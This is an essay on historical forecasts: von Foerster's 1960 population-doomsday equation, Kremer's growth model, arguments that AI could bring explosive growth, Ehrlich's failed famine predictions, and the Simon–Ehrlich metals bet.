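Jevons was right that Britain's cheap coal was limited and that its output would peak within a couple of generations. Hubbert was right about the oil that drillers knew how to extract in 1956. Epoch's researchers were roughly right that the largest developers would near the limits of the supply of human writing in the second half of the 2020s. The only outright failure was their 2022 forecast of when high-quality text would run out, which underestimated the stock.

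Jevons wrongly thought that nothing could replace coal, and Hubbert's method left out any response from the industry. Epoch did better on this point. In its 2024 paper, it named synthetic data and more efficient learning as likely ways round the limit, and expected developers to overcome it. Epoch did misjudge some details, such as expecting only modest gains from better selection of text. A comparison by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 suggests that better data, from larger crawls and cleverer filtering, accounts for much of the progress in text training between 2019 and 2024.

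The speed of adaptation explains part of the difference between the cases. A developer can try a new way of rewriting text in weeks, whereas changing a country's fuel means replacing its ships, boilers and power stations. American oil output fell or stagnated for 38 years before shale reversed the decline, during which the country went through an embargo, petrol queues and two severe price shocks. Shale refutes the claim that American output could only decline after 1970, but it came too late to ease the petrol shortage of 1973.

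## The 1960 equation that set doomsday for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to the world's population since the time of Christ, and the curve went to infinity late in 2026. Jevons and Hubbert each had to estimate how much coal or oil there was before they could work out a date, but von Foerster and his colleagues did not estimate any limit.

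The date, which has now passed, was partly a joke. But the formula stayed within about 12% of the actual population for more than thirty years, and people who expect artificial intelligence to bring explosive economic growth rely on the same mathematics.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with a population in near-paradise, with unlimited food and no dangers. Births and deaths per head stay constant there, so growth is exponential. Ecologists usually go on to assume that crowding lowers the growth rate, which gives the logistic equation and a population that levels off at K. The three accepted that this works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete with one another for whatever there is. Humans, however, can communicate and so can cooperate. The three pictured humanity as a coalition that grows until it is in effect a single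 player in a game against nature, and they supposed that a bigger coalition plays better. In that case the growth rate rises with the population:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

If k is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If k is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, which means that its rate rises with size and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Solving the equation gives

N = C / (t₀ − t)^(1/k)

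where C is a constant and t₀ is the date on which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. The three named t₀ "doomsday".

The reason for such a date is easiest to see when k is 1, because the population then doubles each time the remaining time halves. If 67 years remain, the first doubling takes about 33 years, the next 17, the next 8, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years, so the population becomes infinite when they end. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the population never reaches infinity.

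The historical record did look hyperbolic. The mathematician Hart (2026) points out in *News just in* that the population took more than 300 years to double from half a billion, reaching one billion in 1805. The next doubling took 121 years, and the one after that, to four billion in 1974, took 48.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population, covering the years from AD 0 to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copies of others. They then used least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, and got

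N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 makes k almost exactly 1. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve, which is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers that covers two thousand years. The fit is less impressive because the early estimates are later scholars' reconstructions, not actual counts.

The three clearly had fun with their equation. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it, with the evidence of his time, to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards to find when there was only one person, and got about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

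Friday 13 November 2026 was von Foerster's 115th birthday. Joel Cohen, who proposed the equation for a rising carrying capacity, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 was not precise enough to identify a single day, since a hundredth of a year is nearly four days. The stated error was 5.5 years in either direction, which gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032. The population is now so far below the curve that there is little point in waiting until 2032 to judge the forecast.

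### More people, faster growth

Malthus argued that an extra person makes everyone else a little poorer and so slows growth, whereas in the 1960 equation an extra person speeds it up. Von Foerster and his colleagues concluded that the optimists had been right about food, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and they expected it to do so for at least three more generations. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) notes that they were correct that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. They worried instead about space, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death."

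Even that danger comes very late on the curve. At the start of 2026 the projected population is about 205 billion, which would make the world's land outside Antarctica slightly more crowded than Bangladesh is now. Density reaches one person per square metre only about eleven hours before the end.

Time magazine reported when the article came out that von Foerster did not really believe people would breed to infinity, and wanted to show in an attention-getting way that accelerating growth must end in trouble. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would cut the birth rate by about half, to little more than two children per family, perhaps by taxing larger families heavily.

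### How the forecast did

The table compares the curve with later estimates of the actual population. It also gives the yearly growth rate that the curve implies, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
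| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

For three decades, world population ran ahead of the equation's forecast. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the checks that *Science* printed during that time. The mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in 1975. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" followed in 1987, the year the population passed five billion and the formula gave 4.7 billion. In 1990 he published "The Scientific Revolution in Demography", on the dispute between demographers and the natural scientists who favoured the equation.

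According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, the equation started to become less accurate around 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but that the data up to 2010 no longer supported the model. The actual population fell below the fitted curve in about 1994 or 1995. The formula gives a population of eight billion in 2003, nineteen years before the world reached that number.

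The equation had stopped working long before the two lines crossed. The world's growth rate peaked at about 2.1% in 1968 and then fell, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. By 1987 the formula implied growth of about 2.5% a year, but the real figure was about 1.8%. The population was still above the curve only because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s, and that lead was shrinking. The total still appeared to be on target, but checking the growth rate could have revealed the problem twenty years earlier.

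The reason lay in falling death rates. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, explained in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026) that growth accelerated for centuries mainly because fewer people, and above all fewer children, died. Eberstadt's *Doom and Demography* (2006) makes the same point about the twentieth century, when people did not start having more children but "finally stopped dying like flies". But a death rate can't fall below zero. Once most children survive, growth can speed up only if births rise, and there is a limit to how many children women can bear. From 2009 onwards the curve implied growth of more than 5.5% a year. A birth rate of 55 per thousand, far above the world average of 1960, would not produce that even if nobody died.

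Birth rates fell instead, as they do in the demographic transition. According to Hart, they have dropped since 1960 from five children per woman to 2.2, and from 32 births a year per thousand people to 16, the halving von Foerster had asked for. This happened mostly without the taxes he proposed, though China used far harsher methods. Ediev notes that people almost everywhere tell surveys they want about two children, so in a sense the peoplo-stat already existed.

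### Friday the thirteenth

On 13 November 2026, the Complexity Science Hub, an Austrian research centre, was holding a two-day Doomsday Conference in Vienna on failed attempts to calculate humanity's future, according to Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026). LiFO's *Παρασκευή και 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) reports that some of the scientists there joked about having already phoned their partners to say goodbye.

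The economist Javier Birchenall responded in *Science* that autumn, News.at reports. He accepted von Foerster's mathematics and the equation's long fit with historical data, but thought it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. He warned against doing the same with today's low birth rates, and illustrated this with a mock forecast that extends Japan's present rate of natural decline. At roughly 0.75% a year, Japan's population would fall from 120 million to one person in about 2,500 years.

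In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, objected that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha says the paper's purpose was to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed model of a system that adapts. He is surely right that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population, since the 1960 paper's subtitle makes that outcome conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years.

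Still, the text does not quite support Rocha's reading, because von Foerster and his colleagues did not predict that society would correct itself. They thought that setting up a peoplo-stat would be extraordinarily difficult and would get harder with every year of delay. They also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up. So they made a conditional forecast and argued that only deliberate action would break the condition. The best criticism seems to be Cohen's complaint to Gibbs that von Foerster left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

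### Kremer's model

The idea that people speed up growth by cooperating is rather vague because it leaves out what a larger coalition does better. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990". He also showed that the doomsday equation follows from Malthus's model if the model is extended to include people's new ideas.

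Kremer starts by assuming a Malthusian trap. In the wage equation given earlier, the population L settles at a level proportional to A^(1/α), where A is productivity and α measures how much land matters. Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as productivity.

He then assumes that each person is equally likely to come up with a useful idea. Unlike a field, an idea can be used by everyone at once, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas and everybody gets the benefit of all of them. If π is the rate at which one person's ideas raise productivity, then productivity grows at the rate πL. Population grows 1/α times as fast as that, so

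dL/dt = (π/α) · L²

which is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1. Everyone stays at subsistence the whole time, as Malthus thought, while their number heads for infinity. In the terms of Cohen's equation, each extra person adds capacity for more than one person.

Kremer's first piece of evidence was the population record from a million years ago to 1990. Up to the 1960s, the annual growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population, by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. The 1960 curve implies almost exactly the same figure. The agreement doesn't independently confirm the curve, because both figures come from much the same guesses about the distant past. Kremer took most of his figures for the last 12,000 years from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, whose entries Guinnane considers unreliable.

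His second piece of evidence resembles an experiment. Around 12,000 years ago, melting ice sheets raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between continents. For most of the time until 1500, five populations exchanged few or no ideas with one another. If bigger populations have more ideas, the bigger land areas should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre, and they did. In 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania was about as thinly populated as Australia and had simpler tools. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five areas, people had died out thousands of years before.

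The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, which differed in more than size. The Old World, for instance, also had more of the wild plants and animals that people could farm, which could explain its lead even if the number of inventors had no effect.

Kremer's model also offers a reason why the acceleration ended. In the fuller version, families have more children as they get richer, but only up to a point, beyond which they have fewer. While new ideas come slowly, population growth cancels out any gains in income per person. Eventually ideas come faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise, and once they have risen far enough, births fall. On this account, hyperbolic growth ended because it produced the demographic transition.

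### From population to the economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander carried this argument beyond economics in his essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". In the SSC Podcast version (2019), he called it very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A singularity here is the point at which a fitted curve becomes infinite. Alexander described a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas produce more output, and more output supports more people. World output, like population, had been doubling in less and less time. Around 1960, extra output began to make people richer without making them more numerous, which broke the loop. Growth stopped accelerating and settled into the steady few per cent a year that people now regard as normal.

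In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tested the same idea on economic output in "Modeling the Human Trajectory". He fitted a hyperbolic equation to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BC. He added random shocks so that the model could produce a range of possible futures as well as a single curve. In the median simulation, world output became infinite in 2047.

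Like von Foerster with population, Roodman did not take the prediction of infinite output literally. He saw it as a sign that the world economy is less stable over long periods than a century or two of steady growth suggests. When he let growth use up natural resources, the same sort of equations produced a collapse. This is one of the few cases where the same kind of model leads to both Malthus's worry and the opposite worry, runaway growth.

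Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, followed in 2021 with a report on whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth, which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the recent rate and doubles the economy every two years and eight months. He put the chance of this happening this century at 10% or more. Davidson gave less weight to the historical growth curve than to how AI could speed up growth. He also took seriously what he called the ignorance story, in which the history of growth is too poorly understood to justify confidence in any forecast, including that growth will stay at 2 or 3%.

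### Putting machines in the loop

The argument is that AI could repair the link that broke. A richer country doesn't have more children, but a richer company can buy more computers. If computers can do the work of researchers, extra output again turns into extra minds, and the loop closes. The machines wouldn't need to be cleverer than people. They would only need to do the same work and be cheap enough to copy. (What copying does to the wages of human workers is a separate argument.)

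A slightly more general version of Kremer's model shows what this depends on. Suppose that productivity A grows at the rate

c · R / A^β

where R is the amount of research being done and c is a constant. The new term, β, says how much harder ideas get to find as people use up the easy ones. In Kremer's simplest case β is zero. If β is 3 and the number of human researchers grows by 1% a year, productivity growth settles at a third of a per cent a year, and it fades away altogether if the number of researchers stops growing.

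Suppose machines do all the work, including research, and society spends a fixed share of its output on machine researchers. Research then grows as fast as output. Some inputs, such as land and minerals, cannot be multiplied, and α is now the share of production that depends on them. In the long run, output grows 1/α times as fast as productivity, just as population did in the Malthusian trap. Growth therefore speeds up if 1/α exceeds β. In a 2020 study, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With that value, growth accelerates if fixed inputs account for less than about a third of production, which looks plausible for a modern economy.

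But it would be a mistake to rely on that number. If α is one half, a reasonable figure for a medieval farm, the same β rules out the acceleration that Kremer claimed to find in history. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly in the past than it does now, or one of the estimates is wrong.

### Objections

Some critics doubt that there was ever a hyperbolic trend to restore. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued in a 2020 essay that the figures for ancient output and population are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbolic curve from a few long periods of roughly steady growth, with jumps between them when people took up farming and later industry. This seems a strong objection to Roodman's fit and to any date derived from such a fit. It weakens the argument about AI less, because that argument doesn't depend on data from before 1800. Although its fit to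 the data is doubtful, the argument about AI has a clear mechanism, and in that respect it is better than von Foerster's, which fit the data well but had only a vague mechanism.

Economists object most strongly that bottlenecks would limit growth. If some essential work still needs people, speeding up the rest helps less and less. Suppose machines do nine tenths of all work at no cost, and nothing can substitute for the last tenth. If everyone moves into that tenth, output rises tenfold, an enormous change, and then stops rising. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2017 paper on AI and growth that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The usual candidates for such bottlenecks are laboratory experiments, clinical trials, building permits and the construction of power stations.

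Defenders reply that a bottleneck is also the most profitable thing to automate. They may be right, but the reply assumes that machines can eventually do everything, which is the point in dispute. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them were unlikely to settle the matter. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

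Even if every link holds, no quantity becomes infinite. Growth always slows before the date, as it did when births fell in the 1960s, so the useful forecast is how far growth gets before then. The formula can't predict this, because growth that stops at ten times today's output and growth that stops at a million times can look identical up to the present.

### One laboratory's pace

AI research is the first place to look for a closed loop, because AI systems can work on their own successors. "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (METR, November 2026) gives the most direct evidence so far. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, see internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October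 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

The early stage of a restored loop should look like this, and it is better evidence than a curve fitted to guesses about the Bronze Age. But the evidence is narrow, because it comes from well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check and training therefore works best. Readers outside METR also can't examine much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

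A doubling of speed is not enough to show hyperbolic growth, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. A single step up to a faster steady pace would have produced the same measurement. Developers have also kept adding computing power with money from investors and customers, a source of growth outside the loop. If the pace kept rising after the growth in computing power slowed, that would be much stronger evidence.

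## The Population Bomb and the famines it forecast

In 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues were confident that farmers would keep up with population. Eight years later Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known until then for his work on butterflies, wrote in *The Population Bomb* that farmers had already failed to do so. The book (Ehrlich 1968) opened with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The paperback had sold more than two million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared more than twenty times on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*.

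Ehrlich's forecast is easier to check than most in this tradition because it had a number, a deadline and a cause. It failed badly, although the mid-1960s data behind it were mostly sound and the book describes the new crops that would prove the forecast wrong.

### Predictions and scenarios

Ehrlich made the forecast several times, with different deadlines. In December 1967 he wrote in *New Scientist* that hundreds of millions would starve between 1970 and 1985, according to the Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967). In the prologue to the 1968 book, he put the famines in the 1970s and wrote that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". In the revised edition of 1971, he moved the deadline to "the 1970s and 1980s" and forecast that at least ten million people would starve each year in the 1970s, a "mere handful" compared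 with what would follow.

In 1970 Ehrlich warned that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity, according to CathNews' *The unrealised horrors of the population explosion* (2015). He also thought there was a fair chance that England would not exist in 2000.

The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, fallout from Chinese nuclear devices kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a world war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. Critics who list these among his failed predictions are unfair to him. A Vox column also claims Ehrlich predicted that 65 million Americans would die of famine in the 1980s, but that figure seems to come from a 1970 magazine piece written as if looking back from 2000.

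All three scenarios in *The Population Bomb* include famines, so the famines can be judged as a forecast even though Ehrlich called these accounts scenarios. He expected none of the three to come true as written, but he said they described the kinds of disasters that would occur. In the third, which he offered as the cheerful one, as many as half a billion people starve before the "major die-back" ends in about 1985.

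### The harvests of 1965 and 1966

Ehrlich's argument started with falling death rates. After the Second World War, insecticides and public health campaigns quickly cut mortality in poor countries. Ceylon began spraying DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946, and its death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Birth rates stayed high, so the populations of many poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years.

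Food production per person in those countries had stopped rising around 1958. Then India's monsoon failed two years in a row. In 1966 the world's population grew by about 70 million but food production did not grow, which left 2% less food for each person. Only ten countries grew more food than they ate, and the United States sent India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop.

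Ehrlich then argued that nothing could close the gap in time. American surpluses had gone, most unfarmed land was unfarmed for good reason, and nobody knew how to farm the sea. Birth control would be too slow, since over 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and had yet to have children. Population growth would therefore end through a "death rate solution", which is equivalent to Malthus's positive check.

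Informed people had reasons to believe the forecast. World population was growing faster than ever. The Indian government had predicted in 1959 that a serious food gap would open in 1965–66, and one did. The brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a former diplomat, had published *Famine—1975!* the year before Ehrlich's book. The agricultural forecaster Louis Bean put the odds at two to one that India would harvest between 88 and 96 million tons of grain in each of the next two or three years, too little for its growing population.

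The weak point in Ehrlich's forecast was his treatment of the weather. He attributed the 1967 harvest recovery largely to a good growing year but took the droughts of 1965 and 1966 as signs of the trend. Bean made a similar mistake. India harvested about 94 million tonnes of grain in 1968–69, within Bean's forecast range, then about 99 million and 108 million in the next two years.

### What happened

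| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve to death | 1970s, later the 1970s and 1980s | Famines killed roughly 3 to 4 million people in the 1970s and fewer than 2 million in the 1980s |
| The world death rate rises substantially | As above | It fell from about 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 |
| India will not be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever" | 1971 | India ended American food aid in 1971, imported grain again after later droughts, and largely stopped in the late 1970s |
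| The planet can no longer support humanity | 1985 | World population was about 4.9 billion and growing |

The famine totals are rough because they come from historians' lists of individual famines, but no plausible correction would bring them near 100 million. China's famine of 1959–61 killed more people than all the famines of the next two decades combined.

The largest famines of the 1970s also fit Ehrlich's explanation poorly. The Khmer Rouge government caused the one in Cambodia. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while rice prices soared, so they could not afford the food.

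According to an online encyclopedia article, *The Population Bomb*, the average food supply rose by 24% in calories per person while the world's population more than doubled. The undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 33% around 1970 to about 16% in 2010. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still counted about 670 million undernourished people worldwide in 2024. The 33% figure implies nearly 900 million in developing countries around 1970, when the world had less than half as many people as in 2024.

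In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, according to the encyclopedia article. Such a count has to include the many children who die of infections they would have survived if better fed, and Ehrlich had said in 1968 that starvation usually kills this way. Famine lists miss most of this huge toll. But it averages five to seven million deaths a year, and in 1968 he had estimated that at least three and a half million people were already starving to death each year. He had forecast something far worse than a continuation of the hunger of the 1960s.

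The world death rate shows that famine on the forecast scale did not happen, even without a count of who died of hunger. If 200 million people had starved over ten years, that would have meant 20 million deaths a year in a world of about four billion, or five extra deaths per thousand people. The annual death rate would have risen from about 12 per thousand to about 17, but it fell.

### Short wheat

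The main reason was a new kind of wheat. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, began working in Mexico in 1944 for a programme funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Traditional wheat has a long, thin stem. With a lot of fertiliser it grows a heavier ear, but the stem bends, the plant falls over and much of the grain rots. Borlaug first bred wheat that could resist stem rust, a fungal disease, and then crossed it with a short Japanese type whose stiff stem could hold up a heavy ear.

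He also grew two generations of wheat a year, in regions of Mexico with very different climates and day lengths, and kept only the plants that did well in both. He did this to save time, but it also gave him varieties that would grow in much of the world. Mexico's average yield rose from about 0.75 tonnes per hectare in 1950 to about 3 tonnes in 1970.

India bought 18,000 tonnes of the Mexican seed in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tonnes in 1967. Before the new seed, Indian farmers had never harvested more than about 12 million tonnes of wheat in a year. In the spring of 1968 they harvested 16.5 million, and by 1971 nearly 24 million. India's average wheat yield rose from about 0.9 tonnes per hectare in 1965 to 1.3 in 1971 and is about 3.5 today. High-yielding rice from a research institute in the Philippines followed a similar path. In March 1968 William Gaud, who ran the American foreign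 aid agency, called the change the Green Revolution. Ehrlich's book came out in May, while India was harvesting its record crop.

Ehrlich knew about the new seeds and cited an estimate by Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres with them in 1967–68 and might plant twice as much the next year. He said they had the highest potential of any programme for reducing the coming famines. But he thought their value would take years to establish, and he worried that disease would sweep through large areas planted with a single variety. That worry was reasonable, because in 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop in this way, though seed companies switched varieties within a year or so. He was still wrong to advise governments to plan as if the seeds would fail, when farmers were already harvesting crops grown from them.

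It is very hard to argue that *The Population Bomb* prevented the famine it forecast, because India and Pakistan ordered their seed before the book existed, and few people noticed it even in 1968. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, no major newspaper reviewed it for four months, and Ehrlich first appeared on the *Tonight Show* in February 1970.

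Alarm about famine probably did speed up the development and spread of the new wheat, but it came from warnings earlier than *The Population Bomb*. The geographer Pierre Desrochers describes the book as the latest in a long line of similar works. Fear of overpopulation helped persuade American foundations to pay for crop research in the 1940s and 1950s. During the Indian droughts, President Lyndon Johnson released American wheat a little at a time, partly to press India to spend more on farming.

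### Smaller families

Birth rates had begun to fall in Taiwan, South Korea and Costa Rica during the 1960s, but Ehrlich wrote in the revised edition that there was "no sign" of a demographic transition in the underdeveloped countries. He used Costa Rica as an example of the danger, since its death rate was so low that the population would double between 1966 and 1983 if nothing changed. Women there were already having fewer children, and the population grew by about 60% over that period.

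The fall in births spread to most of the developing world. Births per mother there dropped from about six in 1972 to 2.9 in 2008, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*. Ehrlich attributed the fall to women's education and jobs, access to contraception and the rising cost of a large family.

The 1970s passed without mass starvation because new crops fed a population that grew almost as fast as Ehrlich had forecast. The world's population doubled in about 44 years from 1968, compared with the 37 years in his book. Falling fertility cannot explain this, because it takes decades to slow the growth in the number of people who need food. It mattered more later, when it kept the bigger harvests from ending in a Malthusian trap.

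### Sterilisation in India and one child in China

Ehrlich wanted governments to limit births, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause." He also endorsed the Paddocks' proposal to sort hungry countries as army surgeons sort casualties when they cannot treat everyone, and to send no food to those beyond saving. The Paddocks thought India was probably one of them.

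In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay led a sterilisation drive in which officials had quotas to fill. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writes that more than eight million people were sterilised in 1976–77 and that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. An account reprinted by PJ Media (2018) says that teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not been sterilised, and quotes Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, welcoming the campaign. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths after the operations. Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977.

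The campaign followed the kind of policy Ehrlich had recommended, but there is little evidence that his book caused it. India had run a family planning programme since 1952 and had for years paid people to be sterilised. Chandrasekhar made his proposal before the book appeared. The World Bank and American officials had far more influence in Delhi than Ehrlich did. At most, Ehrlich, as a famous scientist, made compulsion look respectable to the educated Western public whose governments were paying for population programmes.

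China's one-child policy, introduced nationally in 1980, has even less to do with the book. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced it to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had come across European population modelling on a trip abroad in 1978. China had already cut births from nearly six per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979, through an often coercive campaign for later marriage and fewer children. The figure of possibly 100 million coerced abortions under the one-child policy comes from the account reprinted by PJ Media, but nobody has a reliable count. Fertility also fell steeply in Thailand and Bangladesh, which never had a one-child rule, so it is doubtful that China needed one.

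The Indian campaign weakens an argument in Ehrlich's last chapter, "What if I'm Wrong?" He compared his advice to Pascal's wager, in which a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. If he was right, he wrote, population control would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. That left out people sterilised against their will, and people in India and elsewhere who would have gone without American grain. A policy that harms people if the forecast is wrong needs a forecast that is very probably right, and Ehrlich gave no probability for his.

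### Ehrlich's defence

Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne, although only his name appeared on the cover. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) defended the book's message as more important than ever. They regretted its scenarios, which critics had read as predictions, but thought its most serious flaw was that it had been "much too optimistic about the future."

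The best argument for this view is that the Green Revolution postponed the problem without solving it. Borlaug more or less agreed. In his 1970 Nobel lecture he said that the new crops had bought a breathing space of perhaps three decades, and that "the frightening power of human reproduction must also be curbed." The high yields also depend on using up groundwater, which farmers in the Indian Punjab pump faster than rain replaces it, and natural gas, from which factories make most nitrogen fertiliser. The Ehrlichs were in effect saying that humanity had gone into overshoot and that a growing harvest could not show otherwise. Ehrlich held this view to the end of his life, and co-wrote a 2026 estimate of how many people the Earth can support.

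The environmental part of Ehrlich's argument is stronger, and he made it before his famine forecast failed. In 1968 he wrote that environmental damage might in the long run cause more death and misery than any shortage of food, and he named carbon dioxide among the causes for concern. Farming now takes up almost half of the world's habitable land and is the main reason wild species lose their habitat. Nobody pays for this loss, so there is little incentive to find substitutes.

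The historian of science Naomi Oreskes denies that population is the main cause of climate change in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* (Prickly Paradigm Press). She points to the burning of fossil fuels, which has released more than half of all carbon pollution since 1990. She seems to be right about the recent past, because the growth in people and the growth in emissions since 1990 mostly happened in different places. China's emissions more than quadrupled while its population grew by about a fifth. The population of sub-Saharan Africa more than doubled, and the region still produces only a few per cent of the world's emissions. Global totals hide this difference and seem to favour Ehrlich, since population grew by about half and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by about two thirds, leaving emissions per person almost unchanged. Population growth will matter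 more as poor countries grow richer.

*The Population Bomb* was wrong about the direction of change as well as the date. Ehrlich forecast that the death rate would rise and food per person would fall, but for most of the next fifty years the death rate fell and food per person rose. A collapse in fisheries, soils or climate could still bring mass famine one day. That would support his chapter on the environment, but it would not show that his forecast for the 1970s was merely early.

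### Judgements after his death

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. A week later the journalist Gregg Easterbrook called him "the Thomas Malthus of our era" in *How fear of overpopulation transmuted to fear of underpopulation* (2026). Easterbrook noted that Ehrlich had died just as the opposite fear was taking hold, with Elon Musk warning that low birth rates threaten civilisation more than global warming does.

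In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". It focused on his research into how butterfly populations change, which had made his name among biologists before 1968. Demsas objected in the magazine *The Argument* on 3 December that the tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, put quotation marks around "failed predictions" and left out his support for forced sterilisation. She credited him with making specific claims without hedging.

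Demsas has the stronger argument. The predictions did fail, so the quotation marks are hard to justify, and a scientific journal had good reason to discuss why they failed. Her headline, that Ehrlich was wrong about everything, goes too far, since he was close on population growth and warned the public early about pollution and vanishing species. She also writes as though he had chosen which Indian men had fathered enough children, but the three-child limit came from India's health minister, and Ehrlich urged the United States to help enforce it.

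## The Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices

In 1980 Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more, after inflation, in ten years. All five became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Most textbooks on environmental economics tell the story. The result is poor proof that the world isn't running out of resources, though many people treat it as proof. Ehrlich would have won the same bet over most ten-year periods since 1900. Even so, metal prices over that whole time fit Simon's view better than Ehrlich's.

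### Simon's theory

Economists had long replied to Malthus that a rising price encourages substitution. Simon went further in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) and argued that more people make resources cheaper in the long run.

When a population grows or gets richer, it uses more copper, for example, so copper becomes scarcer and its price rises. The higher price makes it worth working poorer ore, recycling scrap and looking for alternatives. Most people who try fail, but a few succeed and others copy them. Their discoveries remain useful after the shortage has passed, so copper ends up cheaper than if the shortage had never happened. A bigger population also has more people who might find new supplies and substitutes, an assumption on which Kremer later built his growth model.

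Only the last step goes beyond ordinary economics. A high price does not guarantee that the eventual solution will be cheaper than what people had before. Simon thought it usually was, based on the historical record.

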